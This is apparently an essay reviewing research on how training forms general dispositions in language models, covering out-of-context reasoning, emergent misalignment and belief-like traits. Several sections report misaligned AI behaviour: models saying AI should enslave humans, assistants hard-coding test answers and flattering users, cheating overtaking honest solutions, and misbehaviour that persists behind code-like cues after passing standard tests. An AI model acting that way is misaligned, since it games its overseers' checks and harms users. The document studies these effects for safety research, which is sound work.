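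T. M. Scanlon accepts that reaching equilibrium doesn't by itself show that a person's views are justified. When two people reach different equilibria, he recommends going back to the point where they diverged and asking who made the better decision. This seems to be the best reply, but it is hard to apply to training. Domingos's theorem assigns each example a contribution to the result, and a developer could in principle trace which examples pushed a model towards an answer. But these pushes aren't decisions that someone made for reasons we could now reconsider.

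Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether justification comes from the state a person reaches or from how they reach it, though their discussion mostly assumes that it comes from the state. On that assumption, a model whose views training had brought into agreement would be as justified as a person who had reflected, but it would not be if justification depends on how the state is reached. In either case, a disposition can exist without being justified, and a model can be reckless as consistently as a person can.

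## Whether training combines evidence scattered over many documents

Reflection also lets people work out things that nobody has told them. A doctor might realise that a dozen patients with the same rash all work at one factory, although the connection can't be seen in any single patient's notes. To notice this, the doctor has to remember the earlier patients and compare them. Language models can sometimes draw such conclusions from their training data, even when the relevant documents never appear together in one context.

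*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context. In the inductive kind, a hidden value affects many training documents, but none of them states it. After training, researchers ask the model questions that look different from those documents and that it can answer reliably only if it has inferred the value.

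### The hidden city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced inductive out-of-context reasoning in *Connecting the Dots* with a geography puzzle. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos names such as "City 50337", then finetuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples, 5,045 for each city. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between one of these hidden cities and another place, usually a known city at least 2,000 km away.

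One distance narrows the city's location to a circle on the globe. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points at most, and a third is usually enough to tell which is correct. The researchers also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km, so locating the city precisely takes more than three distances.

The researchers trained ten models, each with different names for the cities. When asked which city a name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. To check that the models weren't just naming famous cities, the researchers measured how often they gave the same answer when asked about the other hidden cities. This baseline averages 20% for a model that always names one of the five cities but ignores the question. The models also had to pick a local dish from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries. They gave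 the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

The models had some help, because they were told that the names stood for real cities and all five cities were famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby places in Turkey. The distances therefore seem to select among places the model learned about in pretraining, with a bias towards famous ones. This resembles the character view of post-training.

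The inferred fact also didn't determine every answer. The models predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km, but did worse for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden city. A model that has learned that City 50337 is Paris should easily predict the distance to London. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble producing distances outside the range in their training data.

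### Coins, functions and sums

In another task, each training example depended on a single flip of a named coin, which is weak evidence of the coin's bias. If a coin is equally likely to have a 0.7 or 0.8 probability of landing heads, one head raises the probability that it is the 0.8 coin from 50% to only 53%. Telling the two apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips.

After training on 1,500 examples per coin, all the models rated 0.8 as more likely, whichever coin they had trained on, but those trained on a 0.8 coin gave it a higher probability. This difference was enough to identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Training had combined evidence from many flips, although the models' answers reflected it poorly. GPT-3.5 also couldn't distinguish biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 could.

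Another problem was that the models put the probability of heads above 90% for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. Minimizing the loss should have made the two figures match. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why they didn't, but suggest that earlier reinforcement learning may have made the models too confident.

The models could also learn arithmetic functions from individual input-output pairs. After training on examples such as f(19) = 6, they could often write a definition of the function, in this case dividing by 3 and rounding down. They could also define some functions that are probably uncommon in pretraining text, such as x + 883. But the results were erratic. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and showed no sign of being able to define x + 5.

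A version called Mixture of Functions is closer to how dispositions would have to form, because the training data contains no name for the hidden structure. Each model trained on inputs and outputs from two of five functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, with no indication that there were two. GPT-3.5 beat its baseline at picking the right functions from a list of all five, but did poorly. Random picks of two would be right 10% of the time. The questions also began with a prompt in the training format, with the outputs blanked out, so the models still had a cue to what the question was about.

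Finally, the researchers hid eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and trained models only on whether sums of four to six of them were odd or even. GPT-3.5 then gave the correct value of a single variable a probability of 80%, against 50% for guessing, and Llama 3 also beat its baseline. This would be strong evidence of combining if the variables in each sum were all different, because whether such a sum is odd gives no information about any one of them. However, the same variable could appear more than once in a sum, and two copies cancel, so about 18% of the five-variable sums reduce to a single variable and directly show its value.

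### When the combining happens

There are two ways to explain these results. Training may have combined the distances gradually, so that the weights contain something like "City 50337 is Paris". Alternatively, the weights may contain the separate distances, which the model retrieves and combines when someone asks about the city. On the second explanation, training only stores the information, and the conclusion comes from something more like remembering and thinking.

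To choose between them, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents into the context of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them. The model did no better than the baselines on the tasks about cities, coins or sums. It beat the baselines on the two function tasks, but did worse overall than the finetuned models. The researchers reason that a model that can't work out the city from distances in its context is unlikely to work it out from recalled distances. The finetuned models therefore probably learned the city during training.

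Two hundred documents contain enough information for these tasks, though they are far fewer than the thousands used in finetuning. With 200 flips, one can tell with 95% reliability whether a coin has a 0.7 or a 0.8 chance of heads, and eight suitable sums determine all eight variables. GPT-3.5 also improved little or not at all when the number of documents rose from 10 to 200.

A more serious gap is that Treutlein and colleagues didn't let the model write out its reasoning, known as chain of thought. This doesn't undermine their conclusion about when the combining happens, because the finetuned models also had to answer immediately. But the comparison can't show that training combines evidence better than explicit reasoning does. A model that wrote out the geometry might need only a few distances to find Paris. To learn whether training can replace reflection, we need to compare it with written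 reasoning, which they leave for future work.

Some evidence suggests that writing out their reasoning helps models use a structure they have inferred from context. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models read a long random walk through a hidden layout, such as a line, and then had to use that layout in a new task. Many leading models that write out their reasoning did markedly better than open-weight models, though they didn't fully solve the task. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

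In Treutlein and colleagues' comparison, the finetuned model also had more practice at relating distances to locations. This may have made it better at the task in general, and so better at combining distances it recalls. One could test this by finetuning a model on some hidden cities and then giving it the distances for a new one in its context. If it still couldn't identify the new city, recalling distances and combining them would be a much less likely explanation for its success on the cities it was finetuned on.

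Evans, who worked on the experiments, writes cautiously that in some inductive cases "some aspect of the reasoning could be said to take place" during training, as the model learns to compress the data. One proposed mechanism is that finetuning adds a steering vector, which would also mean that the evidence is combined during training.

### Chains of separately learned facts

Models are much worse at combining facts about different things. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, trained LLaMA2-13B on the birth years of fictional people and on which of them were the same age. They then asked the model about facts that followed from the training data but weren't in it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

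| What the model had to infer | Guessing | Trained on the facts separately | Trained on the facts side by side | Facts in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people share a birth year, from the year of each | 50 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100 |
| A person's birth year, from the year of someone the same age | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Whether two people share a birth year, from the fact that each shares one with a third person | 50 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

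This is the reverse of the hidden-cities result, where training did better than placing documents in the context. Hu and colleagues then taught the model to write down the relevant facts before answering. Accuracy on the first task rose to 93.5%, so the model had stored the birth years but hadn't used them without this step. Accuracy on the other two tasks stayed close to chance because the model never retrieved the right person. The training data may partly explain this. The facts about who was the same age came as yes-or-no questions that named both people, so the model had little practice in producing one name from the other.

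Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found the same weakness in GPT-4o and three smaller models. They taught the models facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models answered well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they couldn't, even though their training had included 450 worked examples of such chains.

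The influence kernel may explain why the cities were easier. Every example about the hidden Paris contains "City 50337", so each update can change how the model responds to that name. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" changes how the model responds to "Hay", but the question about Russ's spouse doesn't contain that word. Balesni and colleagues similarly propose that the model learns "Hay" as an output in one fact and as an input in the other, and that its internal representations for the two roles may not match. When the model writes the name down, the name becomes part of its input.

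The models did better when only one of the facts was new. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on new facts, such as fictional people's favourite programming languages, and asked questions such as who created a person's favourite language. The model could recall over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the relevant facts from pretraining, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined them. It scored about 20%, compared with almost nothing when both facts were new. This fits the result for the question about local dishes, where the identity of the city was new but the link between France and its food came from pretraining.

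Putting both new facts in the same training document also helped in this study, but not in Hu and colleagues' study. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may then learn a direct link from Russ to Showing instead of combining the facts.

More recent results are mixed. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained several kinds of network on artificial facts. Standard networks could answer almost no questions whose middle link was missing from the example chains. Two variants of a new design, which passes the middle link on as if the model had just read it, answered almost all of them when trained only to predict answers. But when the new design was trained to predict every word, as in ordinary pretraining, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 results, which Evans describes as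 a notable update on earlier work, show recent models chaining two or three facts from pretraining without writing any steps. One such question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

These limits are relevant to caution. Suppose one training document describes a new drug's effects as irreversible, and thousands of others show people checking before they take irreversible actions. If a user mentions only the drug's name, the model has to connect the two. Even a model that is generally careful about irreversible actions could fail to be careful here, unless it first writes down what the drug does.

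Models' difficulty with chaining facts is also some evidence that training combined the distances. If a model can't connect two separately learned facts when it answers, it seems unlikely to retrieve and combine dozens of distances at that point. But the comparison is imperfect, because a chain has to be followed in order, while a network could process many distances at once.

### Inferring a description from behaviour

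Abduction is reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it, such as inferring from a wet lawn that it has rained. Imran and colleagues tested whether a model can do this when the possible explanations appear only in its training data. They finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without any examples of their conversations. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

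The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier answers were in German, and asked what its name was and how it behaves. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when there was no earlier conversation. But it didn't reliably recognise the other two, and earlier answers full of words that begin with vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three. Success in one of six cases, with a name the model already favoured, is weak evidence of a general ability.

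Imran and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The model may reason in steps, from the German answers to the description and from there to the name. Or training may have placed the name and the description close together in the network's internal space, so that anything German brings up "Pangolin". One could distinguish these by asking the model which chatbot would *not* have given the answers, since association alone wouldn't help with that.

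### Scattered evidence in ordinary text

All these experiments used finetuning data made for the purpose. Treutlein and colleagues point out that combining evidence may be harder in pretraining, where most documents have nothing to do with the fact in question, but they think the greater variety of pretraining text could help.

Grammar provides some evidence about this. A model might learn that "a beautiful five days" is acceptable English from sentences containing "a few days", without reading any phrase with the same construction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested whether such indirect evidence matters for 15 grammatical phenomena in five models. For each phenomenon, the researchers filtered out the sentences that showed it directly, found the 60,000 remaining sentences that most influenced the models' grammatical judgments, and retrained the models without those 60,000. For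 every phenomenon and in every model, accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of comparable sentences at random.

This shows that training on a large body of text can combine indirect evidence that nobody arranged for the purpose, provided that hand-written rules caught all the direct examples. However, a grammatical pattern is more directly visible in the text than the identity of a city or a person's attitude to risk.

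### From a hidden fact to a trait

A model that has inferred that City 50337 is Paris can use this fact when a question mentions City 50337. A cautious model has a harder task, because risky situations don't come with a name that also appeared in every relevant training document. Only one of Treutlein and colleagues' five tasks, Mixture of Functions, lacks such a name.

Facts also don't determine what a model will do with them. In one test with the coins, models could bet 25 or 75 on heads, and GPT-4 generally used what it had learned about the coin to bet well. But its instructions were to win as much as possible. If they had been to lose, the same knowledge would have supported the opposite bets. Similarly, a model could infer from scattered documents that wiping a certain disk is irreversible and still wipe it without checking if it had no tendency to avoid irreversible losses.

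An experiment that Evans describes involves something closer to a trait. Researchers trained a model to choose risky options in financial decisions, using examples that didn't contain the word "risk", and the model then described itself as "risk-loving". The examples taught the risky choices directly, and the model had to infer a general description of them. Its self-description doesn't show that it would also take risks outside finance, for example with patients or disks.

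A model's inferences about itself can move in the opposite direction from its behaviour. When Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o to use words beginning with vowels, the model that had learned the chatbot descriptions took four rounds to reach a level that the comparison model reached only after seven. But the share of answers in which it called itself Axolotl peaked after the second round, then mostly declined, and was below its starting level by the sixth. The researchers suggest that the later training may have made the model forget the descriptions. If so, the habit kept growing while the model was losing the information that had helped it learn the habit quickly.

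## When training favours one general tendency over many local ones

Suppose a model checks before every irreversible action in its training data. It may have one general tendency to check, or it may have learned separately to back up disks, confirm doses and reread contracts. Either possibility fits the training data equally well. In the model with 1,000 contexts, gradient descent favoured the shared weight, but the shared feature was present in every context from the start. Training may do very little to strengthen a general tendency that a model hardly ever shows at first.

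### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to predict what motivations an AI system will have after training. It treats the system as a mixture of cognitive patterns, computations that influence its behaviour. A pattern spreads if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it, much as a gene spreads if it helps its carriers reproduce.

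A coding assistant whose reward depends on passing tests and pleasing users might work out what earns a high score in each task and do that. Or it might have a kludge, the model's term for a collection of narrower aims, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering users. Both can produce the same behaviour in training, including the same cheating. But only the first would lead the assistant to look for new ways of scoring well in a new situation.

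Selection explains why patterns that earn little reward fade, but not which of several equally rewarded patterns becomes dominant. The selection model also leaves out reflection and deliberation, which could affect an AI system's motivations more than selection does.

### A toy model with many environments

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, adds numbers to this picture. Its general pattern is reasoning about how an answer will be graded, but the same mathematics applies to other patterns that help in many tasks. Training takes place in *n* environments, each a different kind of task. In each one, the expected reward is

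$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

where *p* is the chance that the model uses the general pattern, *s* is its success when it does, and *l* is its success when it relies on local habits instead. Each of the three is a sigmoid of an adjustable number, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Training moves each number in proportion to how much a small change in it would raise the reward.

Take *p* = 0.01, *s* = 0.7 and *l* = 0.4, with equal learning rates. The general pattern works much better than the local habit, but the model almost never uses it. These are the pushes at the first step in a single environment:

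| What changes | Formula | Push |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model uses the general pattern | *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*) | 0.003 |
| Success of the local habit | (1 − *p*) *l*(1 − *l*) | 0.238 |
| Success of the general pattern | *p s*(1 − *s*) | 0.002 |

The push on the local habit is 80 times as strong as the push towards using the general pattern, because the model practises the habit much more often. Suppose that any increase in the model's use of the general pattern in one environment carries over fully to all the others, while local habits don't transfer at all. The pushes on the general pattern then add up over environments, and at about 80 environments they overtake the push on each local habit. It would take 8 environments if *p* were 0.1, and 800 if it were 0.001.

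This result depends on the general pattern transferring more fully than local habits do. If local habits transferred just as fully, their effects would add up too, and the ratio would stay at 80 to 1 regardless of the number of environments. If the general pattern worked worse than local habits, more environments would suppress it faster.

This illustration covers only the first step, so it compares speeds at the start, not final outcomes. With 80 environments, the model still uses the general pattern only 1% of the time after that small step. The model's later behaviour depends partly on whether the general pattern improves. If its success rate stayed at 0.7, local habits would eventually do better, and the model would return to them.

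*Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments for which the trained model's average use of the general pattern exceeds a chosen threshold. In its simulations, critical diversity rose as the starting probability fell, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The relationship was similar when environments differed in their starting values and in how much they resembled each other.

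The post's model assumes that every attempt either uses the general pattern or doesn't, that effects from different environments add together, and that getting better at a task through local habits doesn't help the general pattern at all. The post calls these assumptions unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that if a general pattern works only by drawing on local skills, training might just improve those skills directly. The post proposes testing its model on real language models by measuring transfer and success in each environment, but doesn't report such a test.

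### Patterns that earn the same reward

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines patterns that earn the same reward. Suppose a model can complete a task in two ways, each with a reward of 1, or fail and get 0. It starts with probabilities of 20% and 10% for the two ways and 70% for failure, so its average reward is 0.3. The push on each option is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.14 for the first way and 0.07 for the second. The first way's lead therefore keeps growing, even though both ways earn the same reward. When the two start out equal and the model learns from a small sample of attempts, early luck can determine which one it comes to favour.

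Two different motivations can also lead to the same action. Geodesic simulated three runs that began with different mixtures of a good and a bad motivation. All three had the same success curve in training, but only the run that began with more of the good motivation also behaved well outside training. If a general tendency and a set of local habits earn equal rewards, pretraining may determine which one the model learns by making it more likely at the start.

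A head start matters less if the solutions earn different rewards. In the same toy model, an honest solution with an average reward of 0.8 can dominate for a while, but with enough training a cheating solution with a reward of 1 replaces it.

### Learning a rule everywhere or nowhere

Real networks sometimes learn a general pattern all at once. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers tested nine such rules, each with its own obstacle, and varied how often the training games showed a timely switch before applying reinforcement learning.

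In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for some but not all in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned something like "if the usual tool fails, try the other one".

The researchers could predict which runs would succeed. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so a group of attempts teaches switching only if the model switches and wins in at least one of them. The researchers used the model's probabilities before training to estimate how many such groups the whole run would produce. With 10 expected groups, the model had a one in ten chance of learning the rule. With about 35 the chance was even, and with 80 it was nine in ten.

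When timely switches were very rare in the training games, reinforcement learning made them even rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. At one such level, no run learned to switch with the normal amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much. This fits the role of the starting probability in *Physics of RL*, but it doesn't test the effect of diversity, because the number of rules stayed the same.

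Pretraining may also have prepared the model to learn the general rule. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated the pretraining games with two kinds of simulated player, one that switched in time at every obstacle and one that always switched too late. Reinforcement learning may have made the model more likely to play like the first kind, instead of building a rule from nine separate successes, as the character view would suggest.

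### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security hole. They then asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the answers for harm. The finetuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for finetuned GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

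Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Training on the insecure code didn't have it either, on the same questions, when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 did give misaligned answers after training on the teaching examples when the test prompts resembled those examples.

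The effect doesn't depend on post-training. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a pretrained model with no post-training, also gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, and did so more often than the post-trained version. However, it answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put the questions inside a programming task. This makes it harder to separate broad misalignment from the insecure code the model had learned to write.

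The researchers also tested the post-trained Qwen model every 10 steps during finetuning. Models trained on secure and insecure code first differed in the code they wrote. Their answers to the other questions diverged only after about 40 steps, and the gap then grew while the models were still getting better at the coding task. So stopping early would not reliably produce the narrow skill without the broad effect. This order doesn't show that a local habit formed first, because a general tendency would also affect the coding task, where it might be easiest to detect.

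### The search for a narrower solution

A model could write insecure code and behave well everywhere else. If this narrow solution fits the training data just as well, why doesn't training find it? Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a narrow solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and looked for a run with both lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects than another run.

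Some runs seemed to be better by 16 or 17 points out of 100 when tested on only 24 questions, but the largest such difference was between 1.5 and 4.1 points with 200 or more questions. Overall, the runs that fitted the bad advice more closely also behaved worse elsewhere.

This is limited evidence that the general solution is the easier one. Every run started from the same model, used the same data and trained only adapters. Zhang and colleagues didn't find a narrow solution by changing the learning rate, but one could still exist. They also cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which compared a general and a narrow solution directly and found the general one more efficient and more stable.

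Broad misbehaviour could also come partly from losing earlier safety training. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the most highly rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more. A character account doesn't easily explain the effect of the highly rated answers, since they give little reason to infer a malicious author.

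### Spread between tasks and topics

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment spreads more within a topic or within a kind of task. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries) and finetuned a model on harmful answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread further to other topics with the same task than to other tasks on the same topic. Finetuning on harmful medical tutoring, for instance, would affect sports tutoring more than medical summaries.

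They found the same pattern in an artificial world without people or harm. Each input was a sequence of steps written in invented tokens, and each task had two valid answers, such as the last step or the first. They trained a small model to give one kind of answer in every combination of topic and task, then retrained it to give the other kind in just one combination. The change spread to other combinations, and more strongly to those with similar tasks than to those with similar topics. Since the data contain no characters, this kind of spread doesn't require the model to infer anything about character.

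The spread also depended on what the model had learned before. Changes spread more widely across topics when the model already performed the task well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task may use the same computation in every topic, so changing it in one topic changes it in all of them. Pretraining on a larger share of the second kind of answer roughly doubled the spread for the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but made little difference for the easiest.

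### Habits tied to their context

Even broad misalignment tends to weaken as prompts get farther from the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for 822 test prompts, using the model's internal state before finetuning. The correlation between distance and the harmfulness of the finetuned model's answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers compared averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance predicts individual answers less well than this correlation would imply.

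The form of the data also mattered. Bad advice caused about half as much misalignment on ordinary questions when the researchers rewrote it as code without changing its content.

Li and colleagues argue that this counts against the idea that the model acquires a generally evil persona. When they prompted models to be evil instead of finetuning them, harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance on average. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across models, and in Olmo, harmfulness had the same relation to distance whether the model was prompted or finetuned. The influence kernel would also lead one to expect the link between distance and harm.

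A clearer case of a context-bound habit comes from mixing good and bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 20% of them were for fish dishes and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the question was about a road trip.

They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code examples, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

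A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the amount of misbehaviour be

$$f = w_0 + w_1 c$$

where *c* is 1 if the context resembles the insecure code and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at zero. If every training example has *c* = 1 and a target of 1, both weights get the same push and end at 0.5. Half of the misbehaviour therefore appears in contexts without the cue. If the data also include harmless examples with *c* = 0 and a target of 0, the only exact fit is $w_0$ = 0 and $w_1$ = 1. The misbehaviour vanishes from ordinary contexts but is complete when the cue is present.

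If the harmless examples come only after the harmful ones, they reduce $w_0$ to zero but leave $w_1$ at 0.5, so the model still misbehaves somewhat when the cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues also found that, after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, models that had learned to write insecure code could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when prompts resembled code. The two-weight model doesn't explain why, on some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code.

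Even broad misalignment may not be a single tendency. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately across eight models and 13 finetuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

### Quantities that decide the outcome

Whether training produces a general tendency or local habits depends on several things that researchers can measure, most of them before the main training run:

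| Quantity | How to measure it | What favours a general tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | Sample answers before training | The model already shows the general pattern often enough for some attempts to succeed |
| Advantage | Compare rewards with and without the pattern | The general pattern earns more than local habits |
| Transfer | Train in one environment and test in others | The general pattern carries over further than local habits do |
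| Internal similarity | Compare the model's internal states in different contexts | Training contexts resemble the new ones |
| Separating cues | Check which features distinguish examples with the behaviour from those without it | No superficial feature separates them |

These quantities can work against each other. Developers teaching a model caution about irreversible actions might add examples in which the assistant goes ahead with reversible ones, because the model could otherwise become hesitant about everything. But if all the cautious examples involve files and all the bold ones involve recipes, the model may learn to be cautious only about files, since the subject separates the examples as well as irreversibility does. Including both reversible and irreversible actions within every subject would remove that cue.

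The effect of task diversity is the least tested. A direct experiment would train models on the same total number of examples of caution, spread over 5, 50 or 500 kinds of task, and test them on kinds left out of training. If *Physics of RL* is right, caution should spread to the left-out kinds once training includes enough kinds of task, and a model that rarely checks at the start of training should need more kinds.

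## Whether the learned tendency behaves like a single belief or trait

A tendency can spread widely without being a single belief or trait, as the different kinds of emergent misalignment suggest. If one belief produces many responses, changing it should change all of them and have little effect on others. To test this, researchers have to decide in advance which responses should change together. Wu and colleagues took their predictions from a theory of how beliefs work in people.

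### Six beliefs about the self

The theory comes from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, a person's core belief about themselves, such as "I am incapable", shapes their immediate thoughts and rules for living, what they notice and remember, and how they explain events and cope. Someone with this belief who fails a driving test may think "of course I did", remember other failures, blame a lack of ability and never book another test.

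Wu and colleagues trained models on the immediate thoughts alone. They chose three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person reactions from the perspective of each belief, using the same everyday situations for all six. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that names the belief. They then trained a separate adapter on each set of reactions, in ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights.

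The researchers tested the models with a questionnaire by clinicians. It has 96 situations, 12 for each of eight levels of Beck's model, and each situation has six possible replies, one per belief. The researchers computed how probable each reply was, averaged over its tokens, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write anything. They analysed only the five levels that the training questions had not asked about: statements of the core belief, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

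If training on "incapable" gives the model that belief, choices of "incapable" should increase most. If the model picks up only a tone, choices of all three negative beliefs should increase equally. If it learns only wording, the training should not favor any particular belief.

Each item offered six replies, so before training each belief received 16.7% of the choices on average. After training, the models chose the trained belief on 31 to 41% of items, an increase of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points. The increase appeared at all five levels in all ten models. It was between 0.7 and 1.4 times as large as the increase for immediate thoughts, the level used in training.

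Tone explains part of this. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 77% of choices after training had the same tone as the trained belief. If those choices had been split equally among the three beliefs with that tone, each would have gained about 9 percentage points, but the trained belief gained about 23. Across the ten models, the trained belief made up 46.4 to 51.9% of the choices with its tone, compared with the 33.3% expected if only tone mattered.

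The exception was "unlovable", where training increased choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. Among the negative beliefs, clinicians who sorted the replies without knowing the intended answers also confused these two most often, so the problem may lie partly in the replies.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Finetuning on any first-person replies might have shifted the models' choices, so Wu and colleagues also trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations. The neutral replies alone increased choices of "worthy" by 13.9 to 24.4 points. Training on "worthy" increased them by another 5.0 to 16.7 points, and training on the belief had more effect than training on neutral replies for all six beliefs.

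Resemblance to sentences in the training data strengthens the effect, but the effect doesn't depend on it. No reply in the questionnaire appeared word for word in the training data, and only 1.7% shared five consecutive words with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the third of items whose matching reply stood out most for its resemblance to the training data shifted by 39 points, while the third where it stood out least still shifted by 15.

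In another comparison, the researchers tried to predict the change in a model's choices from the changes in the other nine. A description that used only tone predicted 30% of the variation. Adding the trained belief raised this to 40%, and the belief still mattered after the researchers controlled for each reply's similarity in meaning to the training text. When they described the belief in the prompt instead of training on it, the same control removed the effect.

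Adding the opposite of the trained belief raised the figure slightly further, to 42%. After training on "incapable", replies about being capable gained on other positive replies. Wu and colleagues see this as support for Beck's division of beliefs into worth, connection and competence. Topic may explain part of the result, because a model that has read hundreds of reactions about competence may favour any sentence about competence. It doesn't explain all of it, because the trained belief gained about twice as much as its opposite once tone is set aside.

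The result also depended on how the researchers presented the reactions. They trained models on the same sentences in four forms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The model learned to predict the sentences about equally well in all four forms. The larger shift from the model's own replies fits the character view, in which a reply by the Assistant is stronger evidence about the Assistant than a worksheet is.

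Training also changed the models' judgments about others. The models answered the questionnaire on behalf of Sam and Jordan, who never appeared in training. Within each form of training, the shifts in judgments about the model, Sam and Jordan differed by at most 2.4 points. A person who believes "I am incapable" doesn't usually think that everyone else is incapable too, so the models learned something broader than a belief about the self.

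Finally, Wu and colleagues replaced between 20 and 80% of the training replies. The model's preference for the target belief over the other two negative beliefs fell by 6.2 points more when the replacements expressed those other beliefs than when they were neutral. The researchers conclude that the reactions must come from one belief, but part of this drop follows from how they measured it. Training on "worthless" replies increases choices of "worthless", which narrows the lead of "incapable" even if the two beliefs don't interfere with each other. The result is what one would expect if training pools whatever the examples have in common.

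### Answering "I don't know"

The questionnaire is still fairly close to the training data, since both consist of first-person replies to everyday situations. Wu and colleagues therefore also predicted how the beliefs would affect unrelated tasks. In one, they gave models factual multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an added option.

Without that option, the "incapable" and "capable" versions of each model answered about the same number of questions correctly. The table shows the probability each version gave to "I don't know" on the questions both had answered correctly.

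| Model | "Incapable" version | "Capable" version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (three training runs) | 9.8 to 12.9% | 3.1 to 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% |

The "incapable" version was therefore 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to say it didn't know the answer to a question it could answer. It had not copied this from its training data, where only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies contained the phrase "I don't know". The phrase appeared in 5 of the "worthless" replies, yet training on those had a smaller effect.

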